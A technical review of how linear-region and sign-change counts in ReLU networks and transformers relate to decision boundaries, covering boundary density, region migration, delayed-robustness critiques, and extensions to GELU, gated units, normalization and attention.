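f(x) = the limit, as ε shrinks to zero, of (expected amount of boundary inside the ball) / (volume of the ball).

The "amount" is a length if there are two inputs, an area if there are three, and so on. Their main results concern the average of f over the data, which describes a whole network, so a statement about one prompt requires f(x) itself.

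Nobody has to measure any boundaries to compute it, because Patel and Montúfar's Theorem 2 turns the definition into a sum over the hidden units:

f(x) = Σ E[ ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ × ρ(zᵢ(x)) × (1 if unit i is "good" at x, otherwise 0) ].

Here zᵢ is the total of unit i, ρ is the normal density with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and E averages over the noise in the other units' biases.

The density ρ(zᵢ(x)) measures how likely the noise is to move the unit's boundary to x. It is large when the unit's total is close to zero compared with σ.

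The gradient length ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ measures how steeply the total changes at x, and multiplying by it converts this likelihood into a density in input space. For example, if a unit has one input and its total is wx − b, it switches at b/w. That point lies within ε of x when b lies within |w|ε of wx. For small ε, the probability is 2|w|ε times the density of b at wx. Dividing by 2ε, the length of the interval around x, gives |w| times that density, where |w| is the gradient length.

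The last factor indicates whether the unit can affect the output. A unit is good at x if a chain of active units connects it to the output. In a fully connected network, a unit fails this condition only when every unit in some later layer is inactive. Patel and Montúfar found practically no such cases in reasonably wide networks, and they drop the factor when they estimate f. The remaining expression averages, over random draws of the noise, a quantity that requires the gradient of every hidden unit.

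With σ = 0.05, which the paper uses for one of its illustrations, the three units contribute 4.84 (A), 0.003 (B) and 6.84 (C), for a total of 11.7 units of boundary length per unit of area. C contributes the most because its boundary is the closest. The total doesn't suddenly drop to zero as it did in the frame, but it depends on σ. It is 5.2 for σ = 0.025 and 9.0 for σ = 0.1, because a small σ leaves A and C mostly out of range and a large one spreads their boundary length over a wide area.

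The dependence on σ also means that two networks that compute the same function can have different expected boundary densities. Doubling a ReLU unit's weights and bias while halving the weights applied to its output leaves the network's function, its region boundaries and the sign-change count unchanged. But doing this to A cuts its contribution to f from 4.84 to 2.16, because the same noise now moves its boundary only half as far. A comparison between networks, or between stages of training, may therefore partly reflect the size of the weights.

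Patel and Montúfar also tried leaving out ρ and adding up only the gradient lengths. In their two-dimensional example, the resulting map still looked much like the pattern of linear regions. Since this sum doesn't measure how close any unit's total is to zero, much of the pattern in that example came from how steep the totals were.

### Not every boundary matters equally

Gamba and colleagues object to counting regions at all, because neither a local count nor the total measures how sharply the slope changes at each boundary.

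For example, suppose we multiply the three ReLU terms of g, the function from the first section, by 0.01 and keep the constant at −0.5. The region boundaries stay at 0, 1 and 2, so any count of them is unchanged. But the peak falls from 0.5 to −0.49, so the answer becomes "no" everywhere and both flips disappear.

Gamba and colleagues propose the absolute deviation as an alternative. They draw a straight line between the network's outputs at the two ends of a path and measure the area between that line and the actual output. For g between 0 and 2, this region is a triangle with an area of 1, while for the flattened version the area is 0.01.

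They then compared the two measures on 1,024 paths in image classifiers. The rank correlation between the number of regions on a path and its absolute deviation ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, depending on the network and its training. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures rank the paths in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders are unrelated.

In another test they retrained the networks after randomizing 20% of the labels, which a network needs a more crooked function to fit. The absolute deviation rose on almost every path in both architectures they tested. The number of regions rose on 95% of the paths in ResNet18 but on almost none in VGG8, a smaller relative of VGG16. Using the number of regions to judge which network was more crooked would therefore have given the right answer for ResNet18 but the wrong one for VGG8.

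These results concern crookedness rather than closeness to a flip, so they don't refute the hypothesis about decision boundaries. But they show that the number of regions on a path can be a poor guide to how the output behaves along it.

The expected boundary density doesn't fully meet the objection. It takes into account how steep a hidden unit's total is, but it records only whether the unit affects the output and not how strongly. The size of a bend is easy to state, however. When unit i switches, the slope of the output changes by

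‖∇zᵢ‖ × |how much the output changes per unit of change in unit i's output|.

In g, this gives 1, 2 and 1 for the three boundaries, and in the flattened version it gives 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. A count could weight each boundary by this amount. Gamba and colleagues leave it to future work to find a count that gives redundant regions less weight. They also mention rugosity, an earlier measure of curvature by LeJeune and colleagues.

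Even a perfect measure of bending would miss a flip in the middle of a linear region, like the one in g at x = 0.5.

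## Do regions gather where a classifier changes its answer?

The claim that regions gather where a classifier changes its answer comes from experiments by Humayun and colleagues, who trained image classifiers for much longer than usual. In the main experiment, a ReLU network with four layers of 200 units learned to label 1,000 MNIST digits. Training lasted 100,000 steps with 200 images per step, so the network processed every image 20,000 times. Its accuracy on ordinary images peaked early.

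An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make the network mislabel it. After about 10,000 training steps, the network began to label more adversarial examples correctly. Humayun and colleagues call this delayed robustness and regard it as a form of grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples.

### The count near the data

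To explain the change, they tracked the sign-change count, the number of hidden units that change sign across a small frame of points around an input. It went through three phases:

1. It fell at the start of training.
2. It rose around training and test images until the network had fitted its training images.
3. It fell again after about 10,000 steps, shortly before the robustness appeared.

The first two phases also appeared in an earlier experiment by Zhu and colleagues, whose upper bound on the number of nearby regions fell for a few epochs (passes through the training data) and then rose. They stopped after 20 epochs, while the late fall in Humayun and colleagues' MNIST experiment began after about 2,000.

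Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 also showed the late fall. Humayun and colleagues also report it for a small GPT-style language model. In the MNIST networks, the fall came earlier with more units or more training data and later with random labels. The effect of weight decay, which keeps the weights small during training, is less clear. Strong weight decay delayed or removed the fall in a convolutional network, but Patel and Montúfar found that the fall came earlier as weight decay increased in a network with one hidden layer.

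Batch normalization, a standard component of image classifiers, weakened or removed the late fall in the count. It subtracts each unit's average over the current batch of images from the unit's total, then divides by the standard deviation. Subtracting the average puts the unit's boundary in the middle of the batch. If three images give a unit weighted sums of 1, 2 and 6, the threshold moves to their average, 3, which is the value with the smallest average squared distance from all three. Region boundaries therefore stay close to the data unless a learned shift moves them away again. With batch normalization, the convolutional network had higher counts that fell less, and its adversarial accuracy didn't improve late in training. In a ResNet18 trained with batch normalization on ImageNet, a very large photograph collection, the count kept rising.

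### Where the boundaries go

The count near the data can fall for reasons other than region boundaries moving to the decision boundary. Fahradyan and colleagues, for example, attribute the fall in language models to a few very large internal values that move the data away from the units' boundaries. In the MNIST experiment, the count around random images also fell, which Humayun and colleagues found perplexing. The boundaries had to be outside the areas sampled around the data and the random images.

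Humayun and colleagues examined the regions with SplineCam, the tool that draws exact slices. Late in training, slices through three training images showed large regions around the images and a dense band of region boundaries along the decision boundary. Units in the deeper layers contributed most to this pattern. They called the movement of regions toward the decision boundary "region migration."

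Most of this evidence consists of pictures, but they also give four numbers. These come from a network whose starting weights they had multiplied by eight to induce grokking. At step 95,381 they counted the regions in four windows of equal area:

| Window | Linear regions |
|---|---|
| Near the decision boundary | 123,156 |
| Near the decision boundary | 88,362 |
| Away from the decision boundary | 33,273 |
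| Away from the decision boundary | 32,018 |

The windows near the decision boundary contain 2.7 to 3.8 times as many regions. The sign-change count could differ by less, because it counts the boundaries between regions rather than the regions themselves. If these boundaries cross one another freely, the number of regions in a flat window grows roughly with the square of the number of boundaries, so 2.7 times as many regions requires only about 1.6 times as many boundaries. If they run side by side without crossing, the two ratios are about the same.

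That difference is modest for a warning about single inputs, because the distance to the nearest region boundary can vary widely within one network. The four windows also come from one network at one training step, and Humayun and colleagues report that the crowding along the decision boundary periodically increased and decreased during training.

Another problem is that when a slice of this kind passes through training images of different classes, the decision boundary runs between the images, so points close to it tend to be far from the data. If region boundaries are sparse near the data, the picture will then look much as it would if they were concentrated near the decision boundary.

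An earlier experiment has the same ambiguity. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) counted how often units switched along ellipses through three MNIST training digits. Units switched rarely near the digits and more often between them, especially when the digits belonged to different classes. That difference between classes would fit region boundaries gathering where the answer changes, but Novak and colleagues attributed it to distance from the data. A blend of a 3 and a 7 looks less like a real digit than a blend of two 3s, so an ellipse through different classes passes further from realistic images.

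Neither experiment compared points that are equally far from the training images, some on the decision boundary and some well inside one class. This comparison could separate the two explanations. A higher density on the boundary would be evidence for the hypothesis.

### Why it might happen

Humayun and colleagues offer an informal reason for expecting migration. A good classifier's scores can stay nearly constant around the data and change quickly between classes, so bends are most useful between classes. For example, as a single input variable increases, the score might stay at −1, climb to 1 and stay there. The score bends at the bottom and top of the climb, and the answer flips halfway up. If the climb spans an input distance of 0.2, each bend is 0.1 from the flip, and a steeper climb would bring both bends closer to it.

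The argument explains where bends help but doesn't predict how many a network will have there, since with one input, two bends are enough for a climb of any steepness. It also doesn't explain why the migration happens so late, and Humayun and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know.

Patel and Montúfar have a theorem that connects region density to the steepness of the output. It concerns two averages over the data. One is the average length of the gradient of the network's output, which they call the total variation, TV. The other is the average of their expected boundary density, LC. Theorem 7 states that

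LC ≥ TV × L × c / C − ξ − B × C_grad × C_bias.

L is the number of layers. C measures how strongly the later layers can amplify a change in an earlier layer's output, in the worst case over all layers. The constants c and ξ come from the random noise in the biases. In the last term, B is the average number of units that can't affect the output. This term is practically zero in reasonably wide networks.

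The proof has two steps. The first uses the fact that any change in the output has to pass through every layer. At each layer, the gradient of the output is therefore at most C times the sum of the gradient lengths of that layer's units. Adding up the layers gives

L × TV ≤ C × S,

where S is the sum of the gradient lengths of all hidden units, averaged over the data.

The second step gets from S to LC. Both add up the same gradient lengths, but LC weights each by the noise density ρ, which is small for a unit whose total is far from zero. The proof picks a cutoff η and uses the fact that every unit with a total between −η and η has a weight of at least

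c = e^(−η²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The term ξ subtracts an allowance for the units with larger totals.

The bound is informative only if the noise σ is about as large as the totals, because η is constrained in two ways. If η is below the typical size of the totals, the allowance ξ is so large that it cancels everything else, and if η is much larger than σ, c becomes tiny. When the totals are typically around 1 and σ is 0.05, as in the earlier example, η must be above 1. This makes c less than 10⁻⁸⁵, so the theorem allows practically any average gradient. But when the noise is about as large as the totals, LC hardly distinguishes a boundary close to an input from one far away.

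A fall in density doesn't guarantee that the function is getting flatter, because the constant C also changes during training. Patel and Montúfar trained MNIST networks much like the one above and reproduced the late fall in density. When the starting weights were twice their standard size, the average gradient fell along with the density. With standard starting weights, the average gradient sometimes rose while the density fell. They attribute this to growth in C, which lets the output become steeper without an increase in density.

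Also, although the theorem shows that a steep average gradient requires a certain density, the density can be high without a steep gradient. The flattened version of g from the previous section has the same density as the original, but its gradient is a hundred times smaller.

The bound also fails for single inputs. At x = 0.5, where the original g changes its answer, the slope is 1, but with σ = 0.05 the expected boundary density is about 3 × 10⁻²¹, which is effectively zero.

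The decision boundary doesn't appear in the theorem. Patel and Montúfar prove a separate result about flips, but only for networks with one input. Suppose the score at a point is above γ, and the probability density of the data is at least p everywhere within ε of that point. If TV, the average gradient, is at most p × γ, no input within ε has a negative score, because a drop from γ to below zero within that interval would add more than p × γ to the average. With p = 0.1 and γ = 2, an average gradient of 0.2 or less rules out a flip. The argument fails for networks with many inputs, because the score can then drop along a narrow path that takes up almost none of the data's volume and adds almost nothing to the average.

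### Unstable training

The strongest challenge to the original experiments is a preprint by van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*. They reproduced the late rise in robustness using code from Humayun and colleagues, and showed that most of the rise disappears under stronger attacks.

The original attack was projected gradient descent, or PGD. It computes how to change each pixel to increase the network's loss, the error that training minimizes, and takes a small step in that direction. It repeats this several times while keeping every pixel within a set distance of its original value. In most of the new tests this limit was 0.06, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. PGD fails when the gradient of the loss vanishes or doesn't point toward an adversarial example, even if one is close by.

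Van den Beemt and colleagues identify two ways in which very long training goes wrong.

One involves Adam, the training algorithm in these experiments. Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Once a network has fitted its data, the gradients stay tiny for a long time. The divisor becomes tiny too, so the steps don't shrink. A steady gradient of 0.000001 can produce about the same step as a steady gradient of 1. A variant called AMSGrad divides by the largest running average so far. If that average was 0.01, a gradient of 0.000001 produces a step about 10,000 times smaller than Adam's.

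The other problem is rounding. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, adds 1 and a term e^(−gap) for each wrong label, where the gap is how far that label's score is below the right one. Even after a classifier labels every training image correctly, training can keep lowering this loss by making the scores larger, which widens the gaps. At a gap of 17, a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds 1 + e^(−17) to 1. The gradient for the right label then becomes zero, while those for the wrong labels don't. At much larger gaps, e^(−gap) itself rounds to zero, so those gradients also become zero and PGD has nothing to follow. Using 64-bit numbers raises the first limit from about 17 to about 37.

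To test these explanations, van den Beemt and colleagues trained the MNIST network with and without each problem. Training lasted 10 million steps with squared error and 1 million with cross-entropy.

| Loss | Training method | Sign-change count near training images | Late rise in robustness to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Adam | falls late | yes |
| Squared error | AMSGrad | rises, then levels off | no |
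| Cross-entropy | Adam, 32-bit | drops sharply | yes |
| Cross-entropy | Adam, 64-bit | stable | no |

In both runs where the count fell, the loss became unstable. Under squared error, the fall began at about the same time as the instability. Changing either the optimizer or the numerical precision alone prevented both the instability and the fall, which is good evidence that unstable training caused the fall in these networks. Repeated runs with other starting weights and other samples of 1,000 digits showed the same patterns in accuracy and loss.

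Many units also died in the unstable runs, meaning that they were off for every training image. A dead unit can't switch between one training image and another, so these units could explain part of the lower count. They probably don't explain all of it, because in both runs the count began to fall before the dead units accumulated.

The results for ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 are even less favorable to delayed robustness. Accuracy under PGD rose late in training, as Humayun and colleagues had reported. But van den Beemt and colleagues also used a version of PGD that first shrinks the scores, which restores the lost gradients without changing which label scores highest. Under this attack, the networks trained with cross-entropy got almost no answers right. The same happened to those trained with squared error under AutoAttack+, a combination of several strong attacks. Switching to 64-bit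 numbers only postponed the apparent robustness, because scores in a ResNet without normalization grow so fast that they soon exceed that precision too.

This suggests another reason batch normalization prevented delayed robustness. Humayun and colleagues think it keeps region boundaries close to the data. According to van den Beemt and colleagues, normalization controls the growth of the numbers inside the network, so the rounding errors that defeat PGD may never arise. Both explanations could be true, since the first is about the number of regions and the second is about the PGD attack.

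The MNIST networks kept some robustness under the stronger attacks, but only when their training had been unstable. Humayun and colleagues also reported that robustness to AutoAttack increased. Van den Beemt and colleagues suggest that even their strong attacks may have missed some adversarial examples. Alternatively, the instability may have left the network with fewer working units and a simpler function that is harder to attack. If so, a training failure caused both the late fall in the count and the remaining robustness.

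### What the critique leaves open

Van den Beemt and colleagues refute the idea that long training generally makes classifiers robust. They also show that the late fall in the count isn't a normal stage of training for the MNIST network, because it didn't occur when training was stable. They measured the count only in the MNIST networks, so the cause of the fall in the convolutional networks and ResNets remains untested. Patel and Montúfar reproduced the late fall while varying the starting weights and weight decay, but neither change tests for these two problems.

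The critique provides little evidence about the decision boundary, because its counts are for training images, test images and random points. With AMSGrad, the count around training images rose and then leveled off, but the count along the decision boundary could have risen even more. The hypothesis about prompts requires only that regions be denser along the decision boundary. It doesn't require region boundaries to have moved there late in training, or the network to be robust.

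Nobody appears to have measured this difference in a stably trained network. Humayun and colleagues' four windows seem to be the only direct comparison of region counts near and away from a decision boundary. They trained their network with Adam, and its robustness rose and fell periodically, which would fit the instability that van den Beemt and colleagues describe.

Other measurements are related to this question but don't answer it. Piwek and colleagues count the flat pieces of the decision boundary and show one example with 491 pieces and another with 254. A new piece usually begins where the boundary enters another linear region, so the count is roughly the number of linear regions the boundary passes through. Detecting crowding would also require dividing that count by the boundary's length and comparing the result with lines drawn elsewhere. *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via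 Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) counts decision regions, which are connected sets of inputs with the same predicted label, because linear regions are defined without reference to labels. It does not address how the two kinds of region are related.

*Expressivity Saturation* (2026) shows pictures of the linear regions and the decision boundary during training, for networks with two inputs. In one task, separating two interlocking crescents of points, the regions became more structured as training continued, and the decision boundary followed the crescents more closely. The paper concludes that having many regions isn't enough and that they must be arranged to support the right decision boundary. With only two inputs, the pictures show the whole input space, so no slice has to be chosen. But they don't give the density of regions at different distances from the decision boundary.

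Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) report the most extensive recent counts in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*. They used SplineCam on a slice through a zero, a one and a two from MNIST to compare networks trained with and without labels. An ordinary classifier had 12,817 regions in the slice and an accuracy of 88%. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same image, had 4,297 regions and an accuracy of 84%. The difference was much larger on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, where the classifier had 78,178 regions and SimCLR had 8,080.

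One would expect this difference if training with labels adds region boundaries mainly to separate the classes. But the training method also seems to matter. On MNIST, MoCo, which also learns without labels, had 8,731 regions, while a network trained with labels using triplet loss had 7,365. The totals cover the whole slice, so the classifier's additional regions could be anywhere in it. Muthivhi and van Zyl computed the exact shape of every region, and SplineCam can draw the decision boundary in the same slice, so sorting the classifier's regions by their distance from that boundary would take little extra work.

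## Does the count still work with GELU, gated units and attention?

In a ReLU network, the function bends only where the value entering some unit's activation function changes sign. This link is looser in transformers, but one can still count sign changes because every MLP unit also has such a value, called the gate. The signs track the bends more closely in some parts of a transformer than in others.

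### GELU spreads the bend over a band

GPT-2 and many other language models use the activation function GELU(x) = xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. GELU(x) is close to x when x is large and positive, because Φ(x) is then nearly 1, and close to zero when x is large and negative. GELU therefore nearly matches the two straight pieces of ReLU, and the two functions differ noticeably only around x = 0.

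Let φ be the normal density, which is the derivative of Φ. Since φ′(x) = −xφ(x), the product rule gives

GELU′(x) = Φ(x) + xφ(x)

GELU″(x) = 2φ(x) − x²φ(x) = φ(x)(2 − x²).

The second derivative is the rate at which the slope changes. For ReLU it is zero except at x = 0, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1. GELU's slope also rises from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right, but it changes continuously. It climbs from −0.13 to 1.13 between −√2 and √2 (about ±1.41), where the second derivative is positive, and falls by 0.13 in each tail. About 74% of the net rise occurs between −0.5 and 0.5.

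This band has a fixed width in the gate's value, so its width in input space depends on how steeply the gate changes with the input. With steepness 1, the band extends 1.41 to either side of the boundary in input space. With steepness 100, it extends only 0.014, and the unit behaves almost like a ReLU. The sign-change count is the same in both cases. The next layer can cancel this rescaling exactly in a ReLU network but not in a GELU network, so two GELU networks with identical counts can bend by very different amounts.

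### Soft regions

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, extend the idea of a region to smooth units. They treat ReLU as a choice between two linear maps, 0 and z, where z is the gate. ReLU always picks the larger. The soft version gives each map a probability that grows exponentially with its value, so the map z gets e^z / (1 + e^z), written σ(z), and the map 0 gets the rest. The average of the two is

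σ(z) × z + (1 − σ(z)) × 0 = zσ(z).

The resulting function, zσ(z), is SiLU, which other researchers had already found by experiment. Adding a parameter η gives swish, zσ(ηz), which approaches ReLU as η grows and becomes the straight line z/2 at η = 0. GELU, zΦ(z), can be read the same way, with Φ(z) instead of σ(z) as the probability that the unit is on.

A sign change then means that the more probable state has switched. But a SiLU unit is on with probability 0.52 at z = 0.1 and 0.48 at z = −0.1, so it computes almost the same thing on both sides of the sign change.

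The signs can still carry information. Black and colleagues, who use this extension to apply their approach to GELU, grouped pieces of text by their on/off codes in the later layers of GPT-2. One group consisted of references to figures and tables, and another of decimal points in numbers. This is evidence that the pattern of signs reflects what the model is processing, but it doesn't show that many sign changes close together mark a change in the output.

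A linear formula can also be exact at one input without holding across a region. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) writes the GELU in Google's Gemma 3 as its input times a multiplier, then freezes the multiplier at its value for the current input. The frozen version gives the correct output there but the wrong slope. At x = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.69, while GELU's true slope is 0.87. The multiplier is different at every other input, so there is no region to count.

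### A count weighted by curvature

The formulas suggest a replacement for the sign-change count, though this is an inference and not a published measure. For each unit, the replacement takes the slope of the activation function at every point of the frame and subtracts the smallest slope from the largest. It then adds up these differences over all units. A ReLU's slope is 0 or 1, so each ReLU unit contributes 1 if its gate changes sign and 0 otherwise, and the total equals the sign-change count. A GELU unit contributes according to how much its slope varies within the frame.

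Applied to the three units A, B and C from the earlier example, with the frame of radius 0.1, the two counts differ:

| Unit | Sign-change count | Slope change with GELU | Slope change with GELU, weights and biases 20 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.16 | 1.17 |
| B | 0 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| C | 1 | 0.16 | 1.10 |
| Total | 2 | 0.47 | 2.35 |

With the original weights, B bends almost as much as A and C, but the sign-change count leaves it out. With weights 20 times larger, the slope changes nearly match the sign changes. (They can exceed 1 because GELU's slope overshoots.)

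There is also a version for a single point, which replaces the noise density in Patel and Montúfar's formula with GELU's own curvature:

Σ ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ × |GELU″(zᵢ(x))|.

The substitution makes sense because averaging a ReLU over normal noise in its bias gives a smooth function whose second derivative is the noise density. With GELU, the activation function sets the band's width, so nobody has to choose σ. Like the original, this sum doesn't account for how strongly each unit affects the output.

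The difference is largest for small frames. Humayun and colleagues mostly used a radius of 0.005. Across such a frame, a gate with steepness 1 changes by at most 0.01, and GELU's slope by at most 0.008, less than 1% of the jump in a ReLU's slope. A unit whose gate is 0.3 isn't counted, although its curvature is 91% of the maximum. The sign-change count can still work as a sample. If the gates of thousands of units are spread smoothly around zero, the number within 0.005 of zero should roughly rise and fall with the number within 1. This is more plausible for averages over many prompts than for a single prompt, where few gates may be within 0.005 of zero.

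The amount of bending also varies. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) describes transformers in which 90% of the MLP computations are so close to linear that replacing them with a linear map barely affects performance. It attributes this partly to GELU being nearly linear away from zero. But ReLU is also linear on either side of zero, and a unit can be linear at most inputs and still bend sharply between them.

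### What the count did in GELU networks

Humayun and colleagues counted sign changes in three kinds of GELU network. On MNIST, fully connected GELU networks with three to five layers of 200 units went through much the same phases as ReLU networks. A small transformer learned modular addition, or adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. The count around the data fell in its GELU layers during grokking.

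The third network was a GPT-style transformer with 12 layers and 12 attention heads, trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's text. The late fall in the count began before accuracy on new text peaked. It continued while the model became more robust to small changes (up to 0.03 per number) in its token embeddings.

Humayun and colleagues also mapped the count for each layer's MLP on a flat slice of embedding space through three training points. After 197 training steps, the count was very high, especially close to the points. After 372,759 steps, it was concentrated away from them, most clearly in the deeper layers. They conclude that region migration occurs in language models.

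The maps support only the part of that conclusion about movement away from the data. They plot the count but not the decision boundary, so they don't show where the answer changes. SplineCam drew both for the image classifiers, but it requires piecewise linear activation functions. Humayun and colleagues also trained this model with Adam, so the instability that van den Beemt and colleagues found in the MNIST networks could be a cause here too.

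A fall in the count is also harder to interpret with GELU. If gates move from 0.002 to 0.3, the count in a small frame drops even though the units bend about as much as before. If they move from 0.002 to 5, the function has become straighter near the data. Publishing the distribution of the gates alongside the count would distinguish the two cases.

More recently, Fahradyan and colleagues found the same pattern in Pythia 1.4B, also a GELU model, as in the smaller Pythia 160M. During pretraining, the count fell as robustness rose and as massive activations (a few very large internal values) appeared. They attribute the fall to these activations. The fall therefore isn't limited to tiny models, but this is again a trend averaged over inputs, and it doesn't show where the decision boundary is.

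### Gated units multiply two linear maps

Llama, Mistral and many other recent models use a gated unit called SwiGLU. It computes

SiLU(g·x) × (u·x),

where g and u are two separate weight vectors. Here the function is curved even if the gate is perfectly sharp. Replacing SiLU with ReLU gives zero where g·x is negative and (g·x)(u·x) where it is positive. The product of two linear functions is quadratic, so the inputs that share an on/off pattern no longer share a linear formula.

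A gated unit with gate input a and second factor b computes ReLU(a) × b. Suppose the model outputs "yes" when this product exceeds 1. Along the line a = t, b = 3 − t, the product is t(3 − t) for positive t, so the answer changes from "no" to "yes" at t = 0.38 and back to "no" at t = 2.62. The gate stays positive between these points, so the line crosses no region boundary there. A ReLU network would need a region boundary between two such flips along a line, but a gated network does not.

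Not every sign change marks a bend, either. When the sharp gate switches, the slope jumps by ‖g‖ × |u·x|. In the example, the jump at a = 0 has size |b|, so it is 2 at b = 2 and disappears at b = 0, but a sign-change count weights both crossings equally. When layers are stacked, each gated layer can double the degree of the polynomial, so two layers can produce terms of degree four inside one region. The boundaries of the second layer are also curved.

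The bilinear layer is an extreme case. It drops the activation function and computes (g·x)(u·x) for every input, so it has no region boundaries. The count would still return a number, because the layer's gate still changes sign. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* cites earlier work in which bilinear layers remained competitive at language modeling.

These facts contradict *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2024), which states that the piecewise linear formula exactly describes the MLPs of models such as Llama 2 and Mistral. The paper argues that SiLU is the probabilistic counterpart of ReLU, but the probability changes with the input. SiLU's slope is 0.93 at z = 1 and 1.09 at z = 2, even though z is positive at both points. The argument also leaves out the multiplication by u·x, and the paper's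 published code reads only the gate's weights.

The quantities they compute are still well defined. For every token, their code finds the fraction of gates that are positive and the distance |g·x| / ‖g‖ to the nearest place where one changes sign. A classifier can learn to detect toxic text from these numbers whether or not the model is piecewise linear. But the numbers don't support statements about linear regions when the model isn't piecewise linear.

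### Normalization and missing biases

Llama-type models apply RMSNorm before every MLP, dividing each token's vector by its root mean square. Doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged, whereas a linear map would double the result. RMSNorm turns the vector (1, t) into (1, t) × √2 / √(1 + t²). As t increases from 0, the second entry rises from 0, reaches 1 at t = 1, and levels off toward 1.41. It follows a curve with no kink, and no unit has to switch.

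Balestriero and colleagues argue that normalization leaves the partition into regions intact. This is correct for the signs in a model without biases, because dividing by a positive number can't change the sign of g·x. Learned scaling factors tilt the boundaries but keep them flat. However, normalization curves the function inside each region, so the argument doesn't extend to that function.

Without biases, each cell is also a cone. If a unit's total is w·x, multiplying x by a positive number preserves the total's sign, so a cell that contains x contains the whole ray from the origin through x. This can reduce the number of cells. Three lines in general position cut the plane into seven pieces, but three lines through the origin cut it into only six. Normalization has a similar effect in models with biases, because x and 2x become the same vector after normalization and therefore share an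 activation pattern, although the walls between the cones can be curved.

This causes a problem for a frame of fixed radius. Suppose a vector of length 1 makes an angle of 10 degrees with a boundary, which puts the boundary 0.17 away. If the vector is stretched to length 50, the boundary is 8.7 away. A frame of radius 0.5 can reach the boundary in the first case but not in the second, yet normalization makes the MLP's output identical in both. The radius should therefore be proportional to the vector's length in the space before normalization. Otherwise, longer vectors alone may make the count fall during training or differ between two prompts. Placing the frame after normalization also avoids the problem.

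### Attention bends the function without any gate

An attention head computes a query from the current token and a key for each token it can read. It scores each token by taking the dot product of the query and that token's key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors.

If attention covers two tokens with values 0 and 1, its output is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the second token's score minus the first's. This is a smooth S-shaped curve. If the model answers "yes" when the output exceeds 0.7, the answer flips at Δ ≈ 0.85. No gate needs to change sign there, so a sign-change count restricted to the MLPs can be zero at the flip. The token with the largest weight also stays the same, since that changes only at Δ = 0.

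Measuring how much the gradient of the margin changes across the frame would include the bending from attention, normalization and gated units, but it requires a backward pass for every point. Once the gradient is available, dividing the margin by the gradient's length gives a rough distance to the flip without any count.

In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026), Gu, Yang and Zhou extend the theory of linear regions to attention, while acknowledging that transformers aren't piecewise linear. They prove that a transformer of fixed size can approximate a piecewise linear function with any chosen number of regions, as closely as desired on a bounded set, whereas a ReLU network of fixed size has a finite maximum number of regions. Their result concerns what suitable weights could achieve, so it doesn't provide a region count for a particular trained model.

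### Counting regions in the hard-attention limit

Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, count regions after replacing softmax with a maximum, which they do by dividing all scores by a temperature τ and letting τ approach zero. For scores of 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 1, and 0.99995 and 0.00005 at τ = 0.1. In the limit, all the weight goes to the token with the highest score. Similarly, τ log(e^(2/τ) + e^(1/τ)) falls from 2.31 at τ = 1 toward 2, the larger score. Tropical geometry is the mathematics of such limits, in which a maximum replaces addition and addition replaces multiplication.

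With the keys held fixed, each token wins in one cell of the space of possible queries. For a query q and a key k,

‖q − k‖² − ‖k‖² = ‖q‖² − 2q·k,

so the key with the highest score is also the one with the smallest squared distance to q after subtracting ‖k‖². Cells of this kind have flat walls and form a power diagram, a weighted version of the familiar map that assigns every house to its nearest post office.

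One head has at most N cells for N tokens. Several heads cut the same space independently, and each layer can fold the space for the next, as in deep ReLU networks. For a transformer with H heads per layer, L layers and vectors of d numbers, Su and Liu prove that the maximum number of regions grows with the number of tokens as

N^(min(H, d − 1) × L).

With eight heads, doubling the prompt length multiplies the maximum number of regions by about 256 for one layer and about 65,000 for two.

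The limit leaves out a good deal, most of which Su and Liu state explicitly. They vary one query and keep the keys fixed, but in a real model a change to the prompt moves the queries and keys together, which makes the walls curved. Their networks have ReLU MLPs and no normalization. With ordinary values, hard attention returns a constant vector in each cell and jumps at the walls, so Su and Liu use artificial values that change with the temperature to get a continuous piecewise linear function.

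Some of the geometry does survive at normal temperatures. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the winning token and the places where two tokens tie are the same at every temperature. Away from the ties, the output is close to the winner's value vector. If the winner leads by at least δ, the distance is at most

D × (N − 1) × e^(−δ/τ),

where D is the largest distance between the winner's value and any other.

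This guarantee is useful only when the winning token has a large lead. The output is an average of the values, so it is always within D of the winner's value. With 1,000 tokens, the bound improves on D only if δ/τ exceeds 6.9, which means the winner has about 1,000 times the weight of any other token. Keeping the error below 1% of D requires a δ/τ of 11.5. For heads that spread their attention over many tokens, the bound is no better than D.

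One could still count the attention heads whose most-attended token changes across a frame, just as one counts gates that change sign. This count would have the same weakness as the count for GELU, because a token's weight can fall from 51% to 49%, leaving another token with the most weight, while the output hardly changes.

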